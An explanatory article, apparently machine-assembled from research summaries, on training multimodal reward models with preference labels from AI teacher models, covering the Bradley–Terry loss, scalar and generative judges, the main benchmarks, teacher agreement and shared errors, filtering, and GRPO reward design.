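# Training multimodal reward models on AI-generated preferences, and how well they transfer

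## What a multimodal reward model is and what transfer means

A reward model is an AI model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers train it to stand in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read everything a system produces. Its main uses are choosing among several candidate answers and providing the signal that steers another model's training. A multimodal reward model does the same when the prompt or answer contains an image, video or sound as well as text.

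Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label that marks the better one. In an example from *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the prompt is a photograph of a traffic light with the question of how many ways a waiting car could go once the light turns green. One answer is three (straight on, left or right), citing the three-way arrow sign mounted between the signals. The other answer is two, with no explanation. The label marks "three" as better.

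A reward model should get this right by looking at the sign, but it could also do so by favouring the longer or more detailed answer, without using the photograph. Its accuracy on this pair would be the same either way. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty of testing reward models.

The traffic light example is an understanding task, because the image is in the prompt and the reward model checks two text answers against it. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such tasks from generation tasks, where the prompt is a caption and the two answers are images or videos. The reward model then checks each answer against the caption, and may also have to weigh how good it looks. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers nine tasks of both kinds, including answering questions about audio clips, generating sound and 3D objects, and editing images, where the prompt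 and the answer each contain an image.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual way to turn preference pairs into a score is the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from the authors of a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x, a) for the score that the reward model gives to answer a on prompt x, where x includes any image, video or sound. The model's implied probability that a is better than b is

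P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives something close to 1. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer with the winning label:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

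Suppose the reward model gives the three-way answer a score of 2.0 and the two-way answer a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the two-way answer had been the chosen one, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Each pair's effect is proportional to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 here but only 0.05 when the gap is 3, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

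The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next, and that what a reward model learns depends on the comparisons in its training set. Their own comparisons are unusually clean because the two captions differ in one fact but have the same author, length and style. They take a web caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", change the fence to blue, and train the model to score the original higher.

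The loss rewards the model for using any difference that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, relevant or not. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on human captions paired against a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model, which many papers call discriminative, outputs one number per answer. It consists of a pretrained multimodal model, which processes the prompt and one answer, and a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state into the score. Developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to these scores.

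A generative reward model gives its judgment as text. It takes the prompt and, usually, both answers together as input, and ends its output with "A" or "B". In the simplest version, the loss is the negative log probability of the correct letter. Many current models write out reasons first. In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to compare the answers under a fixed rubric of five criteria (fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety) before choosing one. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semi-scalar" for an intermediate type that writes a critique of one answer and then outputs a number.

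The written reasons make a generative model easier to inspect, though they may not describe what produced the verdict. They also take more compute, because a scalar model needs only one pass per answer, while a generative model has to write its text. It often has to do so more than once, since the order of the two answers can sway the verdict. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, ran every comparison five times with the answers in random order and took a majority vote.

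Generative reward models have the advantage that any capable multimodal model can serve as one with a suitable prompt and no extra training. These untrained judges seem to depend heavily on being given both answers at once. When Jin and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each answer separately, its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 53.3%, and the five other models they tested fell by similar or larger amounts. This dependence is probably not a fixed property of generative models. Li, Wei and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, and the version that scored answers separately did better on their benchmark (52.9% against 47.4%).

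Three procedures are common in this field. Supervised fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on worked examples, so that it learns to reproduce the target text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. Best-of-N does not change the model's weights. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it ranks highest.

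Developers can use reinforcement learning at two points, which are often confused. They can use a finished reward model to supply the reward for training another model. They can also use reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model itself, with rewards based on the preference labels. In the standard version that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward model earns one point for following the required format and one for naming the answer that the label marks as better.

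### Why other models supply the labels

Human comparisons are expensive, especially when they involve images, video or sound. Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each item. In pilot rounds, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct 61% of the time, which rose to 75% after the team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. Jin and colleagues labelled their own benchmark and discarded 38% of the samples because the criteria were unusable or the annotators disagreed. Their video clips average 207 seconds, so a labeller who watches the whole clip spends more than three minutes, on average, before starting the comparison.

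The existing data is correspondingly lopsided. For text, Wang and colleagues could draw on a public collection of about a million labelled examples. Jin and colleagues gathered what preference data they could find and added some of their own, with GPT-4o writing the criteria and labels. Their training set has 317,000 pairs, of which about 161,000 concern text answers about images, fewer than 12,000 concern generated video, and none involve audio.

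Test data for audio is also scarce. Kong and colleagues found no suitable benchmark of preferences about real recordings, so they converted the prompts of a text dataset to synthetic speech and kept the original human labels. This tests whether a reward model can follow a spoken request, but it is a poor test of how the model handles background noise, music, or a speaker's tone of voice.

Teachers, meaning AI models that supply the preference labels, the written reasons, or both, are appealing because human labels are scarce. Kong and colleagues used two teachers to label about 41,000 pairs, 11,800 of them about audio, with no human labels in the training set. There are other ways around the shortage. Wang and colleagues train mostly on text preferences and then adapt the model to images and video, while the edited captions of Li, Fan and colleagues need no judge. AI labels are the most direct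 substitute for human ones, but the loss function trains the reward model to match whatever the labels reward, so if a teacher tends to favour a certain style of answer, the reward model can learn that too.

### Four roles and four kinds of transfer

Such a project involves several models with different roles. The teacher supplies the labels. The generators write or render the candidate answers. The backbone is the pretrained model that is trained to become the reward model. The finished reward model is then used to select among the policy's answers or to help train the policy.

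In Omni-RRM, the teachers are GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro. The generators are mostly stronger and weaker members of the Qwen family, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B paired with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The backbone is Qwen2.5-Omni, in a 3-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter version. For the Best-of-N test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is the policy and writes five answers to each question. (The paper also uses "policy" for the reward model itself while it is in training. That is normal usage in reinforcement learning, where the policy is whatever model the training updates, but it blurs the distinction between the judge and the model it judges.)

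Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote some of the audio candidates, served as a backbone, and supplied the answers for the Best-of-N test. The test therefore cannot show whether the reward model would choose as well among answers from an unrelated model family.

Transfer means how accurate a reward model is on material that was not in its training pairs. Because a project has several components, this material can be new in several ways.

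The modality can be new, as when a model that learned from image pairs has to judge answers about video. Or the modality stays the same and the dataset changes, bringing different questions, different labellers and different ideas of what counts as better. This can matter more than it sounds. Jin and colleagues ranked ten models on their benchmark and on VL-RewardBench, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.46. (Their benchmark also adds modalities and written criteria, so the low figure reflects more than a change of dataset.)

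The answers may come from models that generated none of the training data. If most of the chosen answers in training came from one strong model and most of the rejected ones from a weak model, a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's writing style, which is useless for judging answers from other models. Yasunaga and colleagues guarded against this in their benchmark's knowledge and mathematics questions by pairing a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

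Transfer to a new backbone is different because no trained reward model carries over. Developers apply the same data and procedure to another pretrained model and check whether the gains recur. Li, Fan and colleagues developed their method on Qwen3-VL, then applied it without further tuning to GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from a different family. The resulting reward model outperformed untrained GLM on both benchmarks they tried. This suggests that the method can work on another backbone, but it doesn't show how either reward model would perform on a new modality.

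A reward model that transfers well in one way may transfer poorly in another. R1-Reward is a generative reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained without video. Kong and colleagues report that it scored 72.3% on the preference measure of Multimodal RewardBench, an image benchmark separate from its training data, compared with 56.0% for the backbone before reward training. On video, Zhang and colleagues measured 39.0% for R1-Reward and 54.6% for the backbone, so the training that helped with new image questions made the model worse at judging answers about video.

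We can't attribute all of that 15.6-point drop to video, because the video benchmark also has its own questions and generators. Some of the drop also seems to come from erratic output. When Zhang and colleagues sampled nine verdicts per pair and took the majority, R1-Reward gained 14.3 points over a single sampled verdict, and the backbone gained 5.5. Still, the drop is not unique to one benchmark, since Kong and colleagues also found one on a different video dataset (58.7% against 70.5%).

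### The main benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models is a set of preference pairs with trusted labels, and a model's score is the share of pairs on which its preference matches the label. The five benchmarks below appear repeatedly in research on transfer. Hu and colleagues (2025) created MMRB2.

| Benchmark | What the reward model judges | Pairs | Who labelled them | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
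| VL-RewardBench | Text answers about images | 1,250 | Existing human and AI labels plus drafts by GPT-4o, all checked by graduate students | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Text answers about images | 5,211 | Paid experts for 2,421 pairs; answer keys and automatic checks for the rest | 50% |
| MMRB2 | Four tasks, including image generation, image editing and reasoning | — | — | 50% |
| VideoRewardBench | Text answers about video | 1,563 | Three annotators per pair, except for 413 short-answer pairs with existing answer keys | 50% |
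| Omni-RewardBench (Jin and colleagues) | Nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D | 3,725 | Three PhD students, all authors of the paper | 50% without ties, 33% with ties |

A model can score below the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Many models score well below it on VL-RewardBench because of how Li, Wei and colleagues chose the pairs. For the general and hallucination questions, which make up 932 of the 1,250, they kept only pairs that four small models had all judged wrongly. One of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, scores 28.3% overall. When the same team drew pairs at random from a similar mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. A score of 60% therefore means something quite different on VL-RewardBench than on Multimodal RewardBench. Comparing a reward model with its own backbone on the same pairs is usually more informative.

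Omni-RewardBench can allow "equally good" as a third verdict. A generative model has to output a tie explicitly. For a scalar model, Jin and colleagues count score gaps below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself, which somewhat inflates scalar models' results. Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RewardBench*, introduced a separate benchmark with the same name, using automatic labels that people then verified. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

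Researchers disagree about how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness. Li, Wei and colleagues tested six generative judges and found a correlation above 0.9 between the judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and how much they improved Best-of-N selection. Li, Fan and colleagues tested scalar models and found that benchmark rank did not predict Best-of-N rank in either direction.

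## Making preference pairs and having other models label them

Kong and colleagues trained Omni-RRM on Omni-Preference, a dataset with 17,000 pairs about images, 12,200 about video and 11,800 about audio. Each pair consists of two text answers to the same question. The team also published how often its two teacher models disagreed and how often people agreed with the final labels, so readers can estimate what kinds of mistakes remain.

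### From a prompt to a labelled pair

First, a stronger and a weaker generator each answer the same prompt in at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). On images, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is paired with either the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B or LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model from another family. The gap in ability makes it likely that one answer will be better, but the teachers alone label which one it is.

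The two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, receive the same instructions and work separately. Each must imagine an ideal answer, compare the two candidates under the rubric's five criteria, and score each candidate with a whole number from 0 to 10. A 9 or 10 means excellent on every criterion, and 6 to 8 means good overall with minor problems on one or two. The teacher then gives a verdict of A, B or "equal" and writes a comparison of the answers for each criterion. The individual criteria get no scores, so the weight of accuracy relative to, say, fluency is left to the teacher.

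Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is happening?" Both answers correctly mention a woman chopping vegetables, but only answer A adds that a pan behind her is smoking. GPT-4o-mini gives A an 8 and B a 6, and Doubao gives A a 7 and B a 6. Both teachers prefer A, so the pair is kept, with average scores of 7.5 and 6. The margin is 1.5, and Kong and colleagues call any pair with a margin below 2 "hard". Because the teachers' scores differ, the pipeline merges their written reasons criterion by criterion. When the teachers agree fully, it keeps the more complete set of reasons, or picks one at random if both are equally complete, so that neither teacher's writing style dominates.

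Now suppose Doubao takes the smoke for steam and scores the answers 6 and 7. Averaging would still give A a narrow win, 7 to 6.5, but the pipeline discards the pair because the verdicts conflict. It also discards a pair if either teacher calls it equal. (Kong and colleagues are inconsistent about pairs on which the teachers agree on the winner but give very different scores. Their appendix keeps these pairs, while their main text has the pipeline drop them.)

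Six rules then remove more pairs. They drop a pair if the two answers are nearly identical, if either is empty or only a refusal, if the scores contradict the verdict, if part of the written comparison is missing, if both answers are poor, or if the written reasons support the losing answer. Most of these rules catch malformed data. But because one of them excludes refusals, the dataset can't contain a pair in which declining to answer was the better choice, even though safety is one of the five criteria.

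### How often the weaker generator won

The table gives the rates for each pairing of generators. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GPT-4o-mini and the second for Doubao.

| Modality | Stronger and weaker generator | Teacher preferred the weaker | Teacher called a tie | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6%, 2.1% | 1.8%, 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14.0%, 16.9% | 11.5%, 2.4% | 16.6% |
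| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.3%, 16.8% | 10.9%, 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Audio | R1-AQA-7B, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18.1%, 20.2% | 10.3%, 8.8% | 21.1% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 28.8%, 25.1% | 11.7%, 8.3% | 26.6% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.9%, 28.4% | 11.7%, 4.2% | 28.7% |

A developer could always label the stronger generator's answer as better, without using the teachers. For the last pairing in the table, this would have contradicted GPT-4o-mini on about 32% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini judged another 12% to be ties.

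Frequent reversals could mean that the weaker model often gave the better answer, or that the teachers were guessing. There is some reason to suspect guessing on audio, because GPT-4o-mini scored 58.2% on the synthetic-speech benchmark that Kong and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model it was teaching, scored 62.4% before any reward training. GPT-4o-mini also scored lower than Qwen on video (53.9% against 66.3%). Doubao scored 77.0% on video but has no published audio score.

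A low reversal rate creates a different problem, because a reward model can then pick the preferred answer by recognising which model wrote it. LLaVA's answer can win a surviving pair only if both teachers prefer it, and Doubao preferred it just 2.1% of the time. Qwen's answer therefore wins at least 97% of the pairs left after filtering, so recognising Qwen's writing style would be enough to get nearly all of them right. Between the two Qwen2.5-Omni models, the weaker generator could have won up to 40% of the surviving pairs, so recognising the writer would help much less.

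### What people thought of the labels

To check the labels, four annotators with graduate-level experience reviewed 300 surviving pairs, 100 from each modality, split roughly evenly between hard and easy. Their majority preference matched the teachers' label on 83% of pairs. The annotators agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For 79% of pairs, at least three of the four judged the written reasons coherent, grounded in the input and consistent with the verdict.

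With 300 pairs, the 83% has a margin of error of about four points. Audio labels did no worse than the others (85%, against 82% for both images and video), which suggests that many of the audio reversals were genuine. Still, people would have labelled about one pair in six differently. In some of these pairs they saw no difference, which counts as a disagreement because every surviving pair has a winner.

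The check may also somewhat overstate the labels' accuracy. The annotators also reviewed the written reasons, which argue for the label, and Kong and colleagues do not say whether the annotators recorded their own preference before reading them. They also do not give separate results for hard and easy pairs, though most of the wrong labels are probably among the hard ones.

### Errors that agreement cannot remove

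If the two teachers made their mistakes independently, agreement would be a very effective filter. Let p and q be the probabilities that each teacher picks the better answer. Both are right with probability pq and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Among the pairs on which they agree, the share with the correct label is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If two teachers were each right 89% of the time and made errors independently, they would agree on about 80% of pairs, and 98.5% of those labels would be correct. The real teachers agreed on at least 80.6% of video pairs, the share that survived, yet people disagreed with 18% of the video labels they checked. Some of that gap comes from pairs that people called equal and from the extra hard pairs in the sample, but it is hard to explain all of it unless the teachers often made the same mistake.

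The two teachers can make the same mistakes in several ways. The pipeline samples 32 frames from each video, so if both teachers see the same frames, both will miss an event that falls between frames. Neither has a reference answer, so a confident but false detail could easily end up in the ideal answer each one constructs. Both may also favor longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Averaging their scores does not remove a bias they share.

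Research on text models suggests that shared errors are the norm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, which supports the choice of teachers from two companies. But it was also higher for more accurate models, so better teachers may make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

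*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones. The usual formula for effective votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and two judges to 1.4.

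A shared rubric probably doesn't fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of rubric judge and found that the two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria and a tendency to avoid top marks, but the data could not distinguish between them.

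More consistency checks would not catch errors that the teacher models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an error consistently, there is no contradiction to detect. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the teachers, such as human judgments, answer keys, or pairs whose better answer is known in advance, like the edited captions of Li, Fan and colleagues.

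### What filtering does to difficulty

The pipeline disproportionately discards close comparisons, which are the most likely to end in a tie or disagreement. On images, it discarded 10% of pairs when the weaker generator was LLaVA and 17% when it was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is more closely matched to the stronger generator.

The scoring system also limits how close a surviving pair can be. Scores are whole numbers and have to match the verdict, so each teacher must put the winner ahead by at least one point. The average margin is therefore never below 1, and a "hard" pair always has a margin of 1 or 1.5. Comparisons that either teacher judged too close to call are missing from the data.

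Whether that matters depends on why the teachers disagreed. If two answers are equally good, any label is noise, and the dataset is better without the pair. But in the kitchen example, the teachers disagreed because one of them misread the photograph. The other teacher's label was correct and depended on a small visual detail, which is what a multimodal reward model needs to learn. A filter that requires agreement discards any pair that only the better teacher labeled correctly.

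Kong and colleagues had people audit 5% of the discarded conflicts. They report that most involved hallucinated, malformed or rubric-inconsistent outputs, but they give no breakdown, so it is unclear how many good pairs were also discarded.

When Kong and colleagues split three benchmarks by the teachers' score margin, Omni-RRM-7B improved on its backbone by an average of 12.0 points on hard pairs and 6.6 on easy ones. This suggests that the filtering did not leave a model that could only handle obvious cases. But the backbone had more room to improve on the hard pairs. The measure of difficulty also comes from the teachers, so a pair on which both confidently missed the same detail would count as easy.

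### One teacher or several

Using a single teacher is cheaper and keeps more data. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V alone to produce VideoPrefer, an early large dataset for video generation with 135,000 preference labels on 54,000 videos. Each prompt came with four videos, most of them AI-generated, and GPT-4V rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt and for its visual quality. The preferences came from the differences between these ratings.

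Wu and colleagues justified their choice of teacher by testing GPT-4V on an existing set of human judgments, where it matched the human preference 69.65% of the time. The next best model, Gemini Pro Vision, matched it 64.71% of the time. They compared GPT-4V's result with the agreement rate between qualified human annotators, about 70%, and concluded that GPT-4V was a reliable substitute. But the 70% comes from earlier work on text and images, not from people judging these videos, so the comparison is loose.

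Their training results are better evidence. A reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels averaged 66.4% on three human-labelled test sets, against 65.8% for one trained on human labels and 67.5% for one trained on both. The human-trained model had the advantage of training data from the same three collections as the tests, but it had fewer labels to learn from. Wu and colleagues also did not repeat their runs, so a difference of 0.6 points means little. Still, labels from GPT-4V alone were about as useful as the human labels then available, and collecting as many from people would have been expensive.

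*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mixes AI and human labels in its training data. GPT-4o wrote about 73,000 scores of single answers, with reasons. The data also includes 40,100 pairs of answers. GPT-4V's ratings determined the winner in 20,000 of these, which the team picked at random from pairs with an average score gap above 0.6. Another 15,100 had human labels, and the last 5,000 were ties, which the team kept so that the model would learn to recognise them. GPT-4o then wrote the reasons for every pair, often to justify a verdict it had not made.

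On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic agreed with people 73.6% of the time excluding ties, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.4%. On a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tasks, it scored 71.5% and GPT-4o scored 73.6%. A student can evidently get close to a single strong teacher, but these results give little sign that it can do much better than the teacher.

Kong and colleagues compared Omni-Preference with LLaVA-Critic by training the same backbone on an equal amount of image data from each. After supervised fine-tuning, the Omni-Preference model scored 60.5% on VL-RewardBench and the LLaVA-Critic model scored 58.3%. After reinforcement learning, the gap was much larger, at 68.0% to 58.8%, and a model trained on a half-and-half mixture scored 62.0%.

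The second teacher is only one possible cause of this gap. The datasets also differ in their prompts, generators and rubric, and half of the LLaVA-Critic examples scored one answer instead of comparing two. Most of the gap appeared during reinforcement learning, when each dataset had its own reward rules. A fair test would train on the same pairs twice, once with one teacher's labels and once with the reconciled labels of both.

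Adding a second teacher much weaker than the first may also not be worth the lost data. On the video benchmark, Doubao scores 77.0% and GPT-4o-mini scores 53.9%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 52% of pairs and be right on 80% of those. Requiring GPT-4o-mini's agreement would discard nearly half the data to raise label accuracy by about three points over Doubao alone, and shared errors would probably reduce the gain. The actual pipeline discarded far less, presumably because its pairs were easier to judge than the benchmark's.

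Findings on voting panels are mixed, which fits this arithmetic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges mostly made the same errors. Earlier work found that PoLL, a panel of several smaller, diverse models, beat a single large judge across six datasets. A second teacher seems most worthwhile when it is about as good as the first and makes different mistakes. A developer can measure both on a few hundred human-labelled pairs before paying for two sets of labels.

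### Easier questions for open-weight teachers

A developer can also make the teacher's job easier instead of adding another teacher. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to label pairs with open-weight models weaker than GPT-4V. They aimed only to reduce hallucination (false statements about an image) rather than build a general reward model, and they trained the policy directly on the labeled pairs.

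One method has a model answer the same prompt several times with different random seeds. A text model then splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A teacher model answers each question using the image, and a claim is rejected if the teacher gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". When two answers are compared, the one with fewer rejected claims is labeled as preferred.

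With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the teacher, splitting the answers instead of scoring them whole raised the share of pairs that people agreed with from 66.7% to 96.7%. A smaller 12-billion-parameter teacher reached 90.0%, close to the 92.3% for an existing dataset labelled by GPT-4V. These figures are not comparable with the 83% for Omni-Preference, because Yu and colleagues counted a label as correct when the two answers were equally good, while Kong and colleagues counted it as wrong.

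Taking both answers from one model also avoids the problem with the LLaVA pairing, because writing style no longer reveals which answer was preferred. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the chosen answers with human-written ones. These were more accurate, but the policy trained on them mentioned nonexistent objects in 25.7% of its image descriptions, up from 10.1%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy learned superficial differences between human and machine writing. If so, removing such differences within each pair can matter more than improving the chosen answer.

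The approach worked even when a model labelled its own answers. Using its own labels, OmniLMM 12B reduced the share of its descriptions that mentioned nonexistent objects from 19.4% to 4.5%. This suggests that a model can often recognize a claim as false when checking it alone, even if it would make that claim in a long answer.

These labels reflect a narrow idea of quality. The claims exclude opinions, so the labels carry no information about tone or style, and an answer's score doesn't drop when it leaves out something important. Counting errors also favours answers that make fewer claims. Yu and colleagues had to drop some pairs to keep the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers below one word.

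### Keeping only the widest gaps

A stricter filter keeps a pair only when the scores are very far apart. In *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one for a system that edits the emotion and speaking style of recorded speech. A model scored the outputs from 1 to 10, and the team kept only pairs with a gap of more than 8 points, which means a 10 and a 1 if the scores are whole numbers. For pairs rated by people on a five-point scale, the gap had to be more than 3, which means a 5 and a 1. The team used both kinds of pair to train a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

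Such pairs are useful because a single teacher is unlikely to rank them the wrong way round. Random scoring errors rarely turn a 1 into a 10. A systematic bias can still produce wrong labels, because a teacher that favors exaggerated emotion will give it a 10 every time.

The filter also removes every pair that Kong and colleagues would call hard. A reward model should quickly learn to rank a 10 far above a 1, after which it learns little from such pairs. It is never trained directly to tell an 8 from a 6.

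After one round of editing with the finished system, the share of clips in which Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the intended emotion rose from 55.0% to 66.8%. Supervised fine-tuning also contributed to this gain, so it can't be used to measure how good the reward model was. A coarse judge may be enough for this task, since the main question is whether a request for sad speech produced speech that sounds sad. Best-of-N selection needs a finer judge, because the candidates all come from the same policy and are often close in quality.

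## Training the reward model on the teachers' labels

A teacher's judgment of a pair contains a winner, two scores and a few sentences of reasons. A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns only from the winner. A generative reward model can learn from all three, because developers can train it to write judgments like the teacher's.

### A score or a written judgment

Writing out a judgment makes each comparison slow. Kong and colleagues ran Omni-RRM on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, where it took about 265 tokens and 3.6 seconds to compare two answers about an image. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the generative model R1-Reward to rate eight answers per prompt by comparing every answer with every other in both orders, which took 56 written judgments. At Omni-RRM's speed,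 that would take more than three minutes per prompt if the judgments ran one at a time. Their own scalar model needed eight passes per prompt and didn't have to generate any text.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computes scalar scores for all the candidate answers in one pass. The answers go into a single input with a separator between them, and the model computes each score from its internal state at the last token of that answer. The model therefore processes the image or video, often the longest part of the input, once instead of once per answer. With four answers, this was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately.

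A written judgment takes extra time, but it is easier to check, and the model can learn more from its reasons than from a label. When the better answer is also the longer one, as in the traffic light example, a reason that cites the accurate detail shows which difference mattered. But the model also learns the teacher's mistakes and habits of style from the text. Human reviewers who audited Omni-Preference rejected the written reasons for about a fifth of the pairs.

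When both types of model are trained on the same multimodal pairs, neither has a clear lead. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained one of each on the same backbone. With 8 billion parameters, the generative model scored 66.6% on VL-RewardBench and the scalar model 64.3%. With 4 billion, the scalar model led by 61.2% to 60.5%. The 8-billion-parameter generative model reached 75.9% after a longer training procedure that included reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The scalar model wasn't trained on text preferences, so that result doesn't show which type would benefit more from them.

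### Fine-tuning on the teachers' judgments

Omni-RRM's training has two stages, both on the 41,000 pairs of Omni-Preference. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the question with its image, video or audio, both answers, and the five criteria, and learns to reproduce the teachers' reconciled judgment. Kong and colleagues use LoRA, which keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

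The loss for a judgment of T tokens is

loss = −Σ ln P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), summed over t = 1 to T,

where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the teachers' text. Every token counts equally. Since only a few tokens out of a few hundred name the winner, most of this training concerns wording. That may be why it improved accuracy only modestly, from 61.0% for the 7-billion-parameter backbone to 63.7%, averaged over four benchmarks.

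Kong and colleagues describe a critique followed by a verdict, but their templates put the two scores and the winner first, then the reasons, then a final verdict that has to match the winner already named. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasons can't influence its choice of winner and can only justify it.

Learning to write the reasons could still improve the choice, since the same weights produce both. If the benefit comes from this training, a developer who only needs the choice could stop the output once the model names the winner and save most of the 3.6 seconds. This would be easy to test.

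### The reward for a judgment

The second stage is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each pair, the model writes a group of judgments, fixed rules give each one a reward, and training makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format,

with each term between −1 and 1.

The preference term is 0.6D + 0.4S. D is 1 if the judgment names the same winner as the teachers and −1 if it doesn't. S measures how close its scores are to the teachers' averages:

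S = 1 − (error in A's score + error in B's score) / 10.

A judgment gets −1 for the whole preference term if its chosen winner contradicts its scores. "Equal" counts as a wrong answer because every pair left after filtering has a winner.

The rubric term is 0.8 times a coverage score plus 0.2 times a comparison score. Coverage is 1 if each of the five criteria has some text under it. The comparison score depends on whether the text uses words such as "better", "worse" and "than", and whether they favour the answer chosen in the judgment. The format term is 1 for a valid record, −0.5 if the only fault is a final verdict that doesn't match the winner, and −1 for a missing field or a similar fault.

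In the earlier kitchen photograph example, the teachers' average scores were 7.5 for A, which mentions the smoking pan, and 6 for B. One judgment correctly prefers A, while the other mistakes the smoke for steam and prefers B. Both cover all five criteria, with reasoning that consistently supports the choice.

| | Correct judgment | Wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A and B | 8 and 6 | 6 and 7 |
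| Closeness to the teachers' scores (S) | 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95 | 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75 |
| Preference term | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 | −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.30 |
| Rubric term | 1 | 1 |
| Format term | 1 | 1 |
| Combined reward | 0.49 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.99 | −0.15 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.35 |

The wrong judgment still earns a positive reward. This does no harm, because GRPO only uses a reward's position within its group.

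### From rewards to training updates

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the two judgments above make up the whole group, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The correct judgment gets an advantage of (0.99 − 0.67) / 0.32 = 1, and the wrong one gets −1.

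In a larger group, the rarer outcome has the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If the group has seven copies of the correct judgment and one wrong judgment, the mean reward is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Each correct judgment then gets an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65.

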